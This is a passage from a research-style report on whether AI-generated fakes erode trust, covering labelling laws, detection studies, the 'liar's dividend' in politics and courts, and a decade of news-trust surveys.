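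China's rules took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Platforms must verify the labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. In February 2026 regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, TechNode (2026) reported. In April they punished three services, including the video editor CapCut, according to China Daily.

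These figures show that China enforces its rules, but they don't measure what share of AI content carries a label. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* argues that, in practice, regulators try to keep violations within a tolerable range through repeated campaigns.

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put hidden marks in AI images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free public detector (Morgan Lewis, 2026). Only state authorities can enforce the act. From January 2027, large platforms must check uploads for provenance data, and makers of cameras and other recording devices will have duties from January 2028 (California Legislature).

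Early compliance was poor. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies that appeared to meet California's threshold. Seven seemed to have no public detector. Of the six detectors they found, only one recognised every image that its company's tool had made. Some companies may have complied since.

### Marking what is real

The main argument for marking authentic content, instead of or as well as AI content, is that people who want to deceive will avoid marking their fakes, while honest photographers have a reason to sign their work. For example, a county could sign its photograph of a broken levee so that residents can confirm where it came from before deciding whether to leave.

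Marks that verify genuine content could also solve the problem of missing labels, which is that warnings on some headlines lead readers to trust unlabelled ones more. Pawelczyk and colleagues point to an earlier fact-checking experiment in which "verified" labels on some headlines removed this extra trust. But readers have to notice the mark and understand it. In an experiment with 2,870 British adults, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) found that many people thought a genuine news-agency photograph was synthetic, and that labels did little to correct such mistakes.

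Privacy is a serious objection to proof of origin. A record of when, where and on what device a picture was taken can help a newspaper confirm that it shows police violence, but it can also help the police find the photographer. Photographers need to be able to leave these details out, which makes the record less useful as evidence. Proof of personhood raises a similar worry because the issuer of the credential may have handled a user's identity document or iris scan, even if websites learn nothing about the user.

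Proof of origin also costs money. Newsrooms would need compatible cameras and software, and platforms would have to preserve and display the records. A news agency can spread that expense over thousands of pictures but a freelancer can't, and a bystander with an old phone may have no way to sign a picture at all.

As more cameras sign their pictures, viewers have more reason to doubt unsigned ones. Suppose 20 of 100 pictures are fake, and none of the fakes are signed. If cameras sign 10 per cent of the 80 genuine pictures, 20 of the 92 unsigned pictures are fake, or 22 per cent, so an unsigned picture is hardly more suspicious than before. If cameras sign 90 per cent, 20 of the 28 unsigned pictures are fake, or 71 per cent. Viewers would then have good reason to doubt even a genuine picture from a witness who couldn't afford a newer phone.

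## Whether exposure to fakes makes people distrust true content

To find out whether fakes make people wiser or only warier, researchers have to test them on true items as well as false ones.

Discernment is the gap between how often people believe true items and how often they believe false ones. Suppose people believe 70 of 100 true items and 40 of 100 false ones, a gap of 30 points. If they later believe 60 true items and 30 false ones, their general scepticism has increased, but they are no better at telling true from false because the gap is still 30 points. If they instead still believe 70 true items but only 30 false ones, their discernment rises to 40 points.

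The harm from general scepticism depends on how common false items are. Suppose a person sees 1,000 items, of which 950 are true. If the share they believe falls from 70% to 60% for true items and from 40% to 30% for false ones, they believe 95 fewer true items and 5 fewer false ones. That is worthwhile only if believing a false item does more than 19 times as much harm as not believing a true one. This might be the case for an employee who handles large bank transfers, but it is unlikely for someone reading the local news.

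Many experiments use equal numbers of real and fake items. If belief in both kinds falls by 10 percentage points, people shown 1,000 items will believe 50 fewer true ones and 50 fewer false ones. This makes scepticism look much less harmful than it would be in most people's feeds, where fakes are a smaller share of the content.

### How well people spot AI content

People are poor at telling AI-generated content from real content. *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis, pools results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants and reports average accuracy of 55.5 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Accuracy averaged 62 per cent for audio, 57 for video, 53 for images and 52 for text, and none was clearly above chance. The search for papers ended in October 2024, so the analysis doesn't cover generators released since then.

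Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and 2026. Detection accuracy was clearly above chance in all three estimates for voices, three of seven for images and two of 24 for text. The text result is weaker evidence that people can't detect AI text than it seems, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of people in each study and ignored how many items each person judged. By this method, eight reviewers who were right 75 per cent of the time over hundreds of texts would count as no better than chance, and several of the studies had that few participants.

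One study in the review suggests that people are much better at spotting a chatbot when they know they might be talking to one. Of 21 women who chatted with a partner by text, those told beforehand that it might be a chatbot were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent without the warning.

Newer fakes can be easier to spot than older ones. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on pictures of faces. Before training, participants judged about 57 per cent of single pictures correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a 2020 model, and about 78 per cent when they came from GPT-5, whose faces tended to look too polished. But the team didn't retouch the generators' output, and a forger who made 50 faces and kept the most convincing one would presumably fool more people.

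The best recent test for video is *Sure Enough to Share?*, by Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026). In November 2025 they showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking. Half the clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-generated 62.5 per cent of the time, with no bias towards either answer, so they mistook more than a third of the real clips for AI.

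Participants wrongly rejected a lot of real footage, but the experiment made them judge every clip. Someone scrolling through a feed may never ask whether a video is real. In this sample, participants who were overconfident in their individual judgements tended to believe too much. They were more likely to call clips human-made and more willing to share them.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) had 87 people judge 36 clips, half of them AI-made. Participants recognised 57 per cent of the AI clips and wrongly suspected 36 per cent of the real ones, so they answered "AI" slightly less than half the time. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that viewers have a general bias towards assuming that footage is synthetic. Participants were too suspicious only of real nature footage, about half of which they took for AI.

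Research on faces has found a similar pattern. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1 per cent, and people did better on real faces than on fake ones, so they leaned towards judging faces to be real.

*Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled ratings by 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants told true news from false quite well, rating true news 1.12 standard deviations more accurate than false news. But they were better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. Pfänder and Altay conclude that there is more to gain from getting people to believe true news than from getting them to doubt false news.

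These results are compatible because recognizing AI-generated content and recognizing false claims are different tasks. Readers can use what they know about politics to judge a headline, but they have no comparable knowledge for judging whether a stranger's face belongs to a real person. Poor detection of AI images therefore doesn't by itself show that people believe false claims.

### What fakes and warnings do to belief

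The best-known early evidence that fakes reduce trust comes from an experiment Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick published in 2020, in which 2,005 British adults watched versions of a fake video of Barack Obama. The video left more people uncertain than deceived, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less.

*Face Deepfakes* (2025), a review of the technology, summarizes Vaccari and Chadwick's study as finding that exposure to a deepfake reduces trust in news even among people it doesn't completely mislead. This summary leaves out uncertainty, the step between exposure and lower trust. Vaccari and Chadwick assigned the videos at random but couldn't do the same with uncertainty, so people who already distrusted social media may have been quicker to feel unsure.

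Later experiments show more clearly that people find a video less credible when it looks wrong. For *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026), Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 in which 365 Americans watched a lesson about viruses, either as recorded or with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Flaws left by the deepfake software made the lesson less credible. In a separate experiment with 333 people, a filter that added a ghostly double image without any AI had the same effect. Genuine footage from a poor camera could presumably lose credibility in the same way. But the team didn't test whether people who had seen a flawed video went on to doubt other videos, which is the effect the crisis argument depends on.

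Warnings about AI come closer to making people distrust true content. In *Echoes of Doubt*, an experiment with 897 Canadian adults, some participants watched short videos explaining how people can use ChatGPT and Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. This explanation alone made them more likely to call both true and false news false, but no better at telling genuine stories from false ones.

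Advice on spotting fakes works better when it is more specific. After the first test, Guo and colleagues trained half their participants to spot fake faces in general and the other half to spot the typical flaws of one generator. Among people who saw faces from the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5, general training lowered accuracy on single pictures from 88 to 81 per cent, because participants began to reject more real photographs. Training on that model's flaws raised accuracy from 89 to 97 per cent. None of the groups with specific training became significantly worse at recognising real photographs.

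Outside an experiment, however, nobody knows in advance which generator made a picture, so the result in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) is more practical. Brief tips about a few telltale visual flaws improved people's detection of fake images without making them doubt authentic ones. Teaching people about fakes therefore need not make them sceptical of authentic images, although a vague warning that anything could be AI seems likely to do so.

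Skills from this kind of training can last. When 342 of Guo's participants returned after five months, accuracy had not fallen significantly in any group. Among those with general training on Stable Diffusion 3.5, accuracy on single pictures had risen from 80 to 86 per cent. Some of the unwanted suspicion may have worn off, but the rise could also be due to chance.

Even accurate suspicion takes effort. Cindy Shen, a communication researcher at the University of California, Davis, and one of Xue's co-authors, told UC Davis in 2026 that "seeing is believing" used to spare people from constantly questioning what they saw. She argued that making scepticism the default is inefficient because it leaves individuals to deal with a problem that platforms profit from. This is her argument rather than an experimental result, but tests of accuracy do leave out the effort of checking. Someone who takes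 five seconds to check each of 200 posts spends about 17 minutes a day doing so, even if every verdict is right.

Distrust of real content would harm some people much more than others. *What I See is What I Hear* (2026) found that deaf and hard-of-hearing participants rejected many real clips. People who rely on captioned video, remote interpreters and online medical appointments could miss a doctor's genuine instructions if they become too suspicious of what they see.

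### When people think AI wrote it

The experiments so far ask people to find the fakes themselves. But people are often told that AI was involved, and that alone lowers trust. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2024 with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, even when it was true or a person had written it. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that AI had done all the writing without human supervision.

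*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) summarises 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found a similar penalty. Participants had less trust in people who disclosed using AI, because using it seemed less legitimate. This happened whether or not participants had already suspected the AI use.

Readers who don't know that a writer used AI can react in the opposite way. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to write paragraphs about political questions, with and without AI help. About 10,000 readers, who weren't told which paragraphs were AI-assisted, rated those paragraphs as clearer and much more informative. In a follow-up with 8,798 new readers, the more the AI had changed the impression a writer gave, the more readers trusted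 that writer and found them persuasive.

The penalty therefore comes from what readers believe about a text's origin, since the text itself can increase trust. This gives writers a reason to hide their use of AI, because they lose trust if they admit it and may gain some if they don't.

Distrust also depends on whether people think they are seeing a mixture of AI and human writing. In 2019 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues described a "Replicant Effect" in how people reacted to the profiles of Airbnb hosts. Participants trusted the hosts about equally whether they thought AI or people had written all the profiles. When they believed the profiles were a mixture, they distrusted the hosts whose profiles they suspected AI had written. The web is now such a mixture, and since people recognise AI text only slightly better than chance, much of the distrust will fall on human writers.

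Dibia looked for unprompted suspicion of AI authorship in 863 reviews that gave Amazon bestsellers one to three stars. A language model scored each review for signs of it, and only 4.4 per cent clearly raised the suspicion. The share was 35.1 per cent for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews), followed by 5.7 per cent for gardening and less for the other six categories.

Some of these readers were probably right, since they pointed to authors who didn't seem to exist or to chatbot answers left in the text. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow, formulaic writing. Dibia collected the reviews that other customers had found most helpful, so the figures describe the most visible complaints and not the average reader. They still suggest that suspicion is far less common when people are choosing and reading books than when an experimenter makes them guess.

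### A newspaper's experiment on its readers

How people behave after losing confidence in their ability to spot fakes matters more than their survey answers. The best evidence comes from a short picture quiz that the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German daily, invited readers to take in February and March 2025. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

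Half of the 17,199 participants saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The other half saw similar news pictures and had to name the countries where they were taken. Participants got 28 per cent of the questions right in the AI quiz and 88 per cent in the country quiz, so most of those who took the AI quiz learned that they couldn't tell real pictures from fakes.

The AI quiz raised concern about disinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in all six news outlets and platforms in the survey, from TikTok to the Süddeutsche itself, by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations each. Trust in the Süddeutsche fell by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 3, equivalent to two in every 100 readers moving down one step.

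Yet among the roughly 6,000 participants the team could track on the newspaper's website, those who had taken the AI quiz made 2.5 per cent more daily visits than the comparison group over the next three days. The difference then shrank and was no longer statistically significant after the fifth day.

The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, about 97.1 per cent of subscribers in the AI quiz group were still subscribed, against 95.9 per cent in the other group. Campante and colleagues describe this as a drop of about a third in cancellations. The difference amounts to roughly 37 people, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

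The change in attitudes didn't last. Campante and colleagues surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people about a year after the quiz and reported the results in slides from July 2026. They found no effect on concern or on trust in any outlet, and the estimate for concern was precise enough to rule out an effect half as large as the original.

The team uses a model to explain why lower trust and higher use occur together. In the model, readers want accurate reports and every source makes some random errors. AI fakes add errors everywhere, but a careful newspaper can keep most of them out.

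A short calculation shows how this works. A reader who combines two independent reports should weight each by 1 divided by its error variance, the average squared size of its errors. Suppose the newspaper's variance is 1 and a social media feed's is 4. The newspaper then deserves 80 per cent of the weight:

1 / (1 + 1/4) = 0.80

Now suppose that AI fakes add 4 to the feed's variance but only 0.4 to the newspaper's. The newspaper is less reliable than before, but it deserves more of the weight:

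(1/1.4) / (1/1.4 + 1/8) = 0.85

If the newspaper let in as much error as the feed, its variance would rise to 5 and its weight would fall to 62 per cent. In the model, therefore, a newspaper benefits only if it keeps fakes out better than the feed does.

The experiment has two important limits. About 94 per cent of the participants already subscribed, so they had a trusted source to turn to. The quiz also came from the newspaper, and may have partly advertised the newspaper's care with pictures. The team checked whether any hard quiz would have had the same effect, and found that people who struggled with the country quiz did not visit more or cancel less.

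A second experiment with the same newspaper could provide more evidence, but its AEA RCT Registry entry, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), gives no results. According to the entry, the team divided about 150,000 subscribers into three groups in autumn 2025. It emailed one group an article on spotting deepfake videos, emailed another a different article, and sent the third no email.

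### General distrust or a move to trusted sources?

If fakes cause general distrust, people should believe less of everything and use the news less. If fakes instead make people choosier, outlets with a good record for accuracy should gain readers.

An older experiment by Shen and her colleagues counts slightly against the second reading. According to UC Davis, they showed 3,476 people fake images and told some of them that the images came from outlets such as the *New York Times* or NPR. Most participants rated the images as not very credible, and naming an outlet made little difference to the ratings. But the images were fake, so people who ignored the outlet's name were right to do so. The experiment also predates generative AI.

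| Result | Reading it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Canadians called more news false after videos about AI, with no better discernment (*Echoes of Doubt*) | General distrust | It tested one warning, not everyday exposure to fakes |
| Trust fell for every outlet after the AI quiz (Campante and colleagues) | General distrust | The fall was tiny, and a survey a year later found none |
| Quiz-takers visited the newspaper more and cancelled less (Campante and colleagues) | A move to trusted sources | Nearly all were already subscribers |
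| In a mixed setting, people distrusted only the profiles they suspected (the Replicant Effect) | Choosier readers | Suspicion often falls on the wrong writer |
| An outlet's name hardly changed belief in images (UC Davis) | Against a move to trusted sources | The images were fake |
| Training on one generator's flaws left belief in real photographs intact (Guo and colleagues) | Neither, since discernment improved | People rarely know which generator to expect |

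The data on visits and subscriptions deserve the most weight because they record what people did over weeks and months. They suggest that people turn to sources they trust, at least if they already have one. There is also evidence of general distrust, but the effects are small or appear right after a warning, and the one study that tested for them a year later found none. None of these experiments can show what several years of daily exposure would do.

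Both readings can also be true of the same person. After the quiz, Süddeutsche readers reported slightly less trust in the newspaper and then opened it more often, so a fall in trust in a national survey needn't mean that people are turning away from the news. Politicians who call real evidence fake may also find it harder to persuade someone who then checks a newspaper.

The AI quiz led the newspaper's heaviest readers to make about one extra visit every four days, but it didn't increase visits among the lightest readers, although their concern about disinformation rose just as much.

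## Dismissing real evidence as fake

Readers who can't tell real pictures from fakes may turn to a newspaper they trust, as the Süddeutsche's readers did. But a politician can also use their doubts to dismiss a damaging recording as fake.

In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) named the advantage that liars gain from public awareness of fakes the "liar's dividend". Once people know that software can produce a convincing fake recording, a guilty person can more plausibly claim that a genuine recording is fake. Some people who would have believed the recording then doubt it, and the guilty person keeps support they would otherwise have lost.

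Chesney and Citron argue that the dividend grows with "success in educating the public about the dangers of deep fakes". Voters who are taught to question videos also learn to take false denials seriously. Chesney and Citron add that people like information that suits them, so the existence of fakes gives a politician's supporters an excuse to ignore a genuine recording. Some supporters may privately think the recording is real and still welcome a way to defend the politician.

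### Ordinary lies and honest doubt

A politician can dismiss a real recording by saying "I never said that" or by claiming it is AI-generated. Both responses ask people to take the politician's word, but the second also relies on what people know about fakes. If the plain denial works just as well, AI has not given liars any additional advantage.

Sincere doubt about evidence can look the same from outside as a deliberate attempt to dismiss it. On 21 October 2026, four days after severe riots in France, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign political leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. Such images did exist, but Popular AI (2026) points out in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* that he didn't identify the ones he meant. A vague warning like this can lead people to doubt genuine footage, even if it is sincere.

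Sometimes nobody can establish whether a denial is a lie. People disputed the authenticity of sex videos that allegedly showed the Malaysian deputy minister Shamsul Iskander and the Brazilian governor João Doria. If the videos were fake, the two men were victims of deepfakes and did not benefit from the liar's dividend.

### Five experiments on denial

The main evidence comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five online experiments run with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about one of four real scandals in which a former politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Two of the scandals involved Democrats and two involved Republicans. Most participants read about the remark, but in two of the experiments some watched a roughly ten-second clip of it.

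Participants then saw either no response from the politician or a denial invented by the researchers. Some denials encouraged general doubt, as Bashar al-Assad did when he responded to an Amnesty International report by saying, "You can forge anything these days." Others blamed political opponents, to rally supporters. Finally, participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

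The two experiments that included video gave these gains in support over silence, in standard deviations:

| | Text, general doubt | Text, blaming opponents | Video, general doubt | Video, blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 | None | None |
| November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 | None | 0.14 |

("None" means no statistically significant gain.)

Across all the text experiments that compared a denial with silence, the average gain was 0.17 for denials that raised general doubt and 0.21 for those that blamed opponents. In February 2021, about 44 per cent of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who saw a denial.

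Only one of four attempts to dismiss video evidence worked. It came just after the 2022 midterm elections, when people may have been feeling more partisan. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen to 8 per cent, from 22 per cent in the first experiment. If Chesney and Citron are right, the liar's dividend should grow with awareness, but this result is weak evidence for that because the two experiments recruited people through different websites.

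The wording of the denials may also partly explain the gap between text and video. To accept the video denials, people had to believe that somebody had made a deepfake, which is a more specific claim than the text denials' claim that a story was false, and perhaps a harder one to believe.

These results weaken the case that AI is to blame for the liar's dividend. The tactic worked best against written reports, and people have always been able to make up quotations without AI. In another of the experiments, 2,996 people read an apology, a flat denial or a claim of misinformation. The claim of misinformation did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations, but its lead of 0.06 over the flat denial could be due to chance. Much of the dividend may therefore be the benefit liars have always gained from denying things. Schiff and colleagues suggest another possibility, that flat denials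 themselves work better now that people expect fake news, but they can't test it with their data.

It is also unclear how many participants believed the denials. Three of the experiments found no significant effect on belief in the scandal. In a later one, which asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, belief fell from 44 per cent to about 35. The denials didn't lower trust in the media compared with silence. A single denial therefore seems able to help a politician without making people more distrustful of the news in general, although only 23 to 33 per cent of those who saw no denial trusted the media.

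The gains could be smaller outside an experiment. Participants saw the denial straight after the scandal, and the researchers had removed most signs of which news outlet reported it. Readers who see a trusted newspaper's name on a story have more reason to believe it. In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim wiped out the gain, although that gain was only 0.08. On the other hand, these were minor scandals about retired politicians. The gains could be larger for a serving leader, who has more to lose and has allies who will repeat the denial for weeks.

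### A later test with video

All five experiments predate public tools that could generate realistic video from a prompt. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) tested video again in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, but they did their fieldwork in early 2024, well before Sora 2.

In one study, 182 people recruited through German-language websites watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and were told that the politician was allegedly drunk. Half then read an apology, and half read a claim that the video was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, the deepfake claim raised ratings of one politician's leadership ability from 2.97 to 4.39 and of the other's from 3.01 to 4.07.

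That is an improvement of about one standard deviation, ten times the advantage of denial over apology that Schiff and colleagues found for text. But no participant saw a politician stay silent, so the experiment can't separate how much the denial helped from how much the apology hurt. An apology for being drunk at work confirms what a viewer would hold against a leader. The participants, mostly students, also had no stake in either politician's career.

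The denial made people more inclined to think the video was manipulated, but that suspicion accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings. Some viewers had doubts even without a denial. After one of the politicians had apologised, people who saw his clip were on average undecided about whether it was manipulated. Slurred speech can sound like a slowed-down recording, so drunkenness may be unusually easy to deny in this way.

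Later experiments on false denials are hard to find, so it remains untested how well such denials work on people who now see convincing AI videos every week.

### Denials outside the laboratory

In mid-2023 a leaked recording captured the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men expressing embarrassing views on the country's 2018 revolution and its leaders. Ardol said rivals had made the recording with AI, and argued that his voice was easy to copy because samples of it were public. Investigations later showed the recording was authentic.

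The denial seems to have failed even before that. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement. About 96 expressed distrust of it and two believed him. People who reply to a politician on X aren't a cross-section of the public, and many of them plainly disliked him already. The most common reason for distrust was that AI couldn't have produced the recording, in which several people talked over one another and used inside jokes and local slang. That was a good argument in 2023, but it gets weaker as speech models improve, so the same denial might convince more people today.

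US President Donald Trump has described the tactic openly. *All the Times Trump Has Falsely Claimed Something Is AI* (Novak, 2026) quotes him as saying, "If something happens really bad, just blame AI." He made the remark in September 2025, when reporters asked about a video of a bag falling from an upstairs White House window. Trump said the video was probably AI-generated, although his press office had already confirmed it was real.

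A far more serious case followed in July 2026, when a Fox News reporter asked Trump about the bombing of an Iranian school by American forces. The bombing had killed around 150 people according to the United Nations and 182 according to Iranian state media. Pictures from the site showed fragments that appeared to come from American Tomahawk missiles. Trump accepted that old intelligence or a mistake might have led to the strike, but said it was "also possible that those images that you have are AI-generated". Novak found no evidence that the images were AI-generated.

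The deaths were on record independently of the pictures, so the remark could cast doubt only on the evidence about the missiles. It is unknown whether the remark saved Trump any support. He had also partly conceded the reporter's point, so his denial was weaker than Ardol's.

Genuine footage can also lose credibility when the person in it wants people to believe it. During the war with Iran, the spread of AI videos led people to mistake a real video from the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, for a fake, according to the encyclopedia article *Liar's dividend*. In March 2026 he posted what a *New York Times* headline cited there called a "proof of life" video. For people who think the first video was fake, a public appearance in front of independent witnesses would be more convincing than a second video. In Gabon, a claim that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake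 helped provoke a failed coup. In such cases, any benefit from the disbelief goes to opponents of the person in the video.

### A denial in court

The Greek article *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"; Βλαχάκης, 2026) lists Tesla among those who have cast doubt on genuine video. The case concerned Walter Huang, who died in California in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with its Autopilot software on. His family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements he had made on the software's safety, including some in a 2016 interview at a public conference. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember the details and that, like many famous people, he was the subject of deepfakes.

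Tesla's lawyers argued that recordings of Musk might be fake, without claiming to know that any particular one was. In April 2023 the judge, Evette Pennypacker, called this argument deeply troubling. She reasoned that accepting it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and later avoid responsibility. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath. Tesla settled the case a year later, before trial.

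The judge therefore rejected the denial. Unlike voters, she could make the speaker testify under oath about whether he had said the words.

### Loyal supporters and repeated denials

Some evidence suggests that such denials work mainly on people who are already loyal. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

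But Schiff and colleagues found that blaming opponents for a written story raised support by 0.17 standard deviations even among people from the opposing party, compared with 0.28 among the politician's own side. People from the opposing party typically moved from strongly rejecting the politician to merely rejecting them, which wouldn't change many votes, while people from the politician's own party moved from neutral to supportive. The sceptics are therefore roughly right that the votes gained come from the politician's own party, but the tactic can still do harm. A politician in a safe seat may need only those voters, and a genuine recording might otherwise have persuaded them to choose someone else.

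Dismissing real evidence as fake should stop working if too many people do it. Suppose 100 people each face a damaging recording, of which 90 are genuine and 10 are fake. The 10 innocent people all call theirs fake. If 30 of the 90 guilty people do the same, 30 of the 40 disputed recordings are genuine, or 75 per cent. If all 90 do, 90 per cent are genuine, the same share as before anyone denied anything, so voters learn nothing from a denial. Innocent people then lose too, because voters have no reason to believe their denials either.

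However, if 50 of the 100 recordings are fake and everybody denies theirs, a denial has an even chance of being true. On this reasoning, liars have more to gain from a real increase in fakes of politicians than from warnings about them. But voters don't know how many recordings are fake, and frequent warnings may lead them to overestimate the number.

### When nothing else can settle it

There is usually other evidence besides the disputed video. Musk gave his interview in front of an audience, and the White House press office knew about the bag. When several phones film the same event from different angles, someone who calls one video fake has to explain the others.

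This reply fails when there is only one recording, it comes from a closed setting, and everyone else who was there has a reason to lie or keep quiet. Suppose a guard films an assault in a prison cell. The other guards could lose their jobs, the prisoner may be dead or too frightened to speak, and the only surviving copy may be a compressed file forwarded several times. A signature from the camera would help, but it might reveal who filmed it.

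The reply also fails when the truth comes out too late. If a recording appears three days before an election and experts need three weeks to examine it, whoever calls it fake only has to convince voters until the polls close.

Calling real evidence fake can help the accused even in a court with the time and experts to examine it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, considers a military commander who is confronted with a video of himself giving an unlawful order and claims that somebody cloned the audio. His claim can have procedural value even if the judges eventually reject it. Prosecutors might have to hire specialists, for example, or find the person who filmed the order and persuade them to testify against him.

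## What a decade of trust surveys shows

If fakes were reducing trust across whole countries, surveys that repeat the same question year after year should eventually show it. Several such surveys now cover the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but they measure different things, and researchers designed most of them to study journalism or privacy, not AI.

### Trust in news around the world

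The broadest series comes from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, a research centre at Oxford University that publishes the annual Digital News Report. It measures how many people think they can trust most news most of the time. For the 2026 report, the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 97,000 adults online in 48 markets, according to Chua (2026), in *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*. The average share who trust the news has moved like this:

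| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 42% | 38% | 44% | 42% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 37% |

The institute first asked the question in 2015, in only 12 countries, so averages from the first few years aren't comparable with later ones. It has also added countries since 2018, which makes small changes in the average hard to interpret.

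After three years at 40 per cent, average trust in news fell three points in 2026, to its lowest level since the series began. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets. The drop in the average is better evidence of a real fall than this count. National samples of about 2,000 people can easily be off by a point or two, so even if trust hadn't changed anywhere, the surveys would still show a drop in nearly half of the markets. In the average, the random errors in 48 samples mostly cancel out.

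The institute also asks people whether they are concerned about what is real and what is fake online. The share who said they were rose four points in 2026, to 62 per cent. Of the long-running questions, this one comes closest to the fear behind the crisis argument. But it doesn't mention AI, and 54 per cent were already concerned in 2018, when the usual worry was "fake news" written by people.

Trust in the news brands that people use most held up better than trust in news overall. Jim Egan, the report's lead author, says people "continue largely to trust news providers they are most familiar with". YouGov's *Trust in Media 2026* (2026), which covers 48 large outlets and 17 online sources in the United States, similarly found that although trust in many outlets fell, the most and least trusted ones are largely the same as in earlier years.

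### Two American series that disagree

Gallup has asked Americans since 1972 how much they trust the mass media, such as newspapers, television and radio, to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. In the 1970s, between 68 and 72 per cent had a great deal or a fair amount of trust. Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* puts the share at 53 per cent in 1997, 44 per cent in 2004 and 28 per cent in 2025. The share had already fallen to 32 per cent in 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release.

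Trust in the mass media, as measured by Gallup, recovered to 33 per cent in September 2026, one point higher than in 2016. The increase came mainly from Republicans, whose trust rose from 8 to 22 per cent (Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). Independents' trust also rose, from 27 to 31 per cent, while Democrats' fell from 51 to 50.

Pew Research Center finds a large fall over the same decade. It asks people how much they trust the information they get from different kinds of source, and counts those with "a lot of" or "some" trust. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) gives these figures:

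| | Feb 2016 | July 2019 | June 2021 | Aug 2022 | Sept 2024 | Mar 2025 | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National news organisations | 76% | 75% | 58% | 61% | 59% | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Local news organisations | 82% | 85% | 75% | 71% | 74% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Social media sites | 34% | 39% | 27% | 33% | 37% | 41% | 37% | 38% |

(Pew changed the wording of its question over the decade, and its 2016 figure for social media covers only internet users.)

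The results probably differ mainly because of the starting point. Gallup took its 2016 reading during a bitter presidential campaign that had sharply reduced confidence, and by 2018 confidence was back at 45 per cent. Pew took its first reading in February 2016, before most of that campaign. The questions also set different standards. Someone who thinks a newspaper is usually right but slanted could have "some" trust in its information and still doubt that the media report "fully, accurately and fairly".

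Only Pew's figures for social media are much use as evidence about online trust, and they rose slightly. The optimists in the 2016 expert canvass could therefore cite those figures, while the pessimists could cite the ones for national news.

Pew's figures also swing too fast for a slow build-up of AI content to be the main cause. Trust in national news fell by 11 points between March and September 2025, then recovered more than half of that in a year.

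### Trust in the internet itself

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the polling company Ipsos ran an annual survey about the internet as a whole. According to TimesLIVE's *Trust on the Internet is in decline, CIGI-Ipsos global survey shows* (2016), they were reporting a decline in trust as early as April 2016, when people were worried about how companies and governments handled their personal data.

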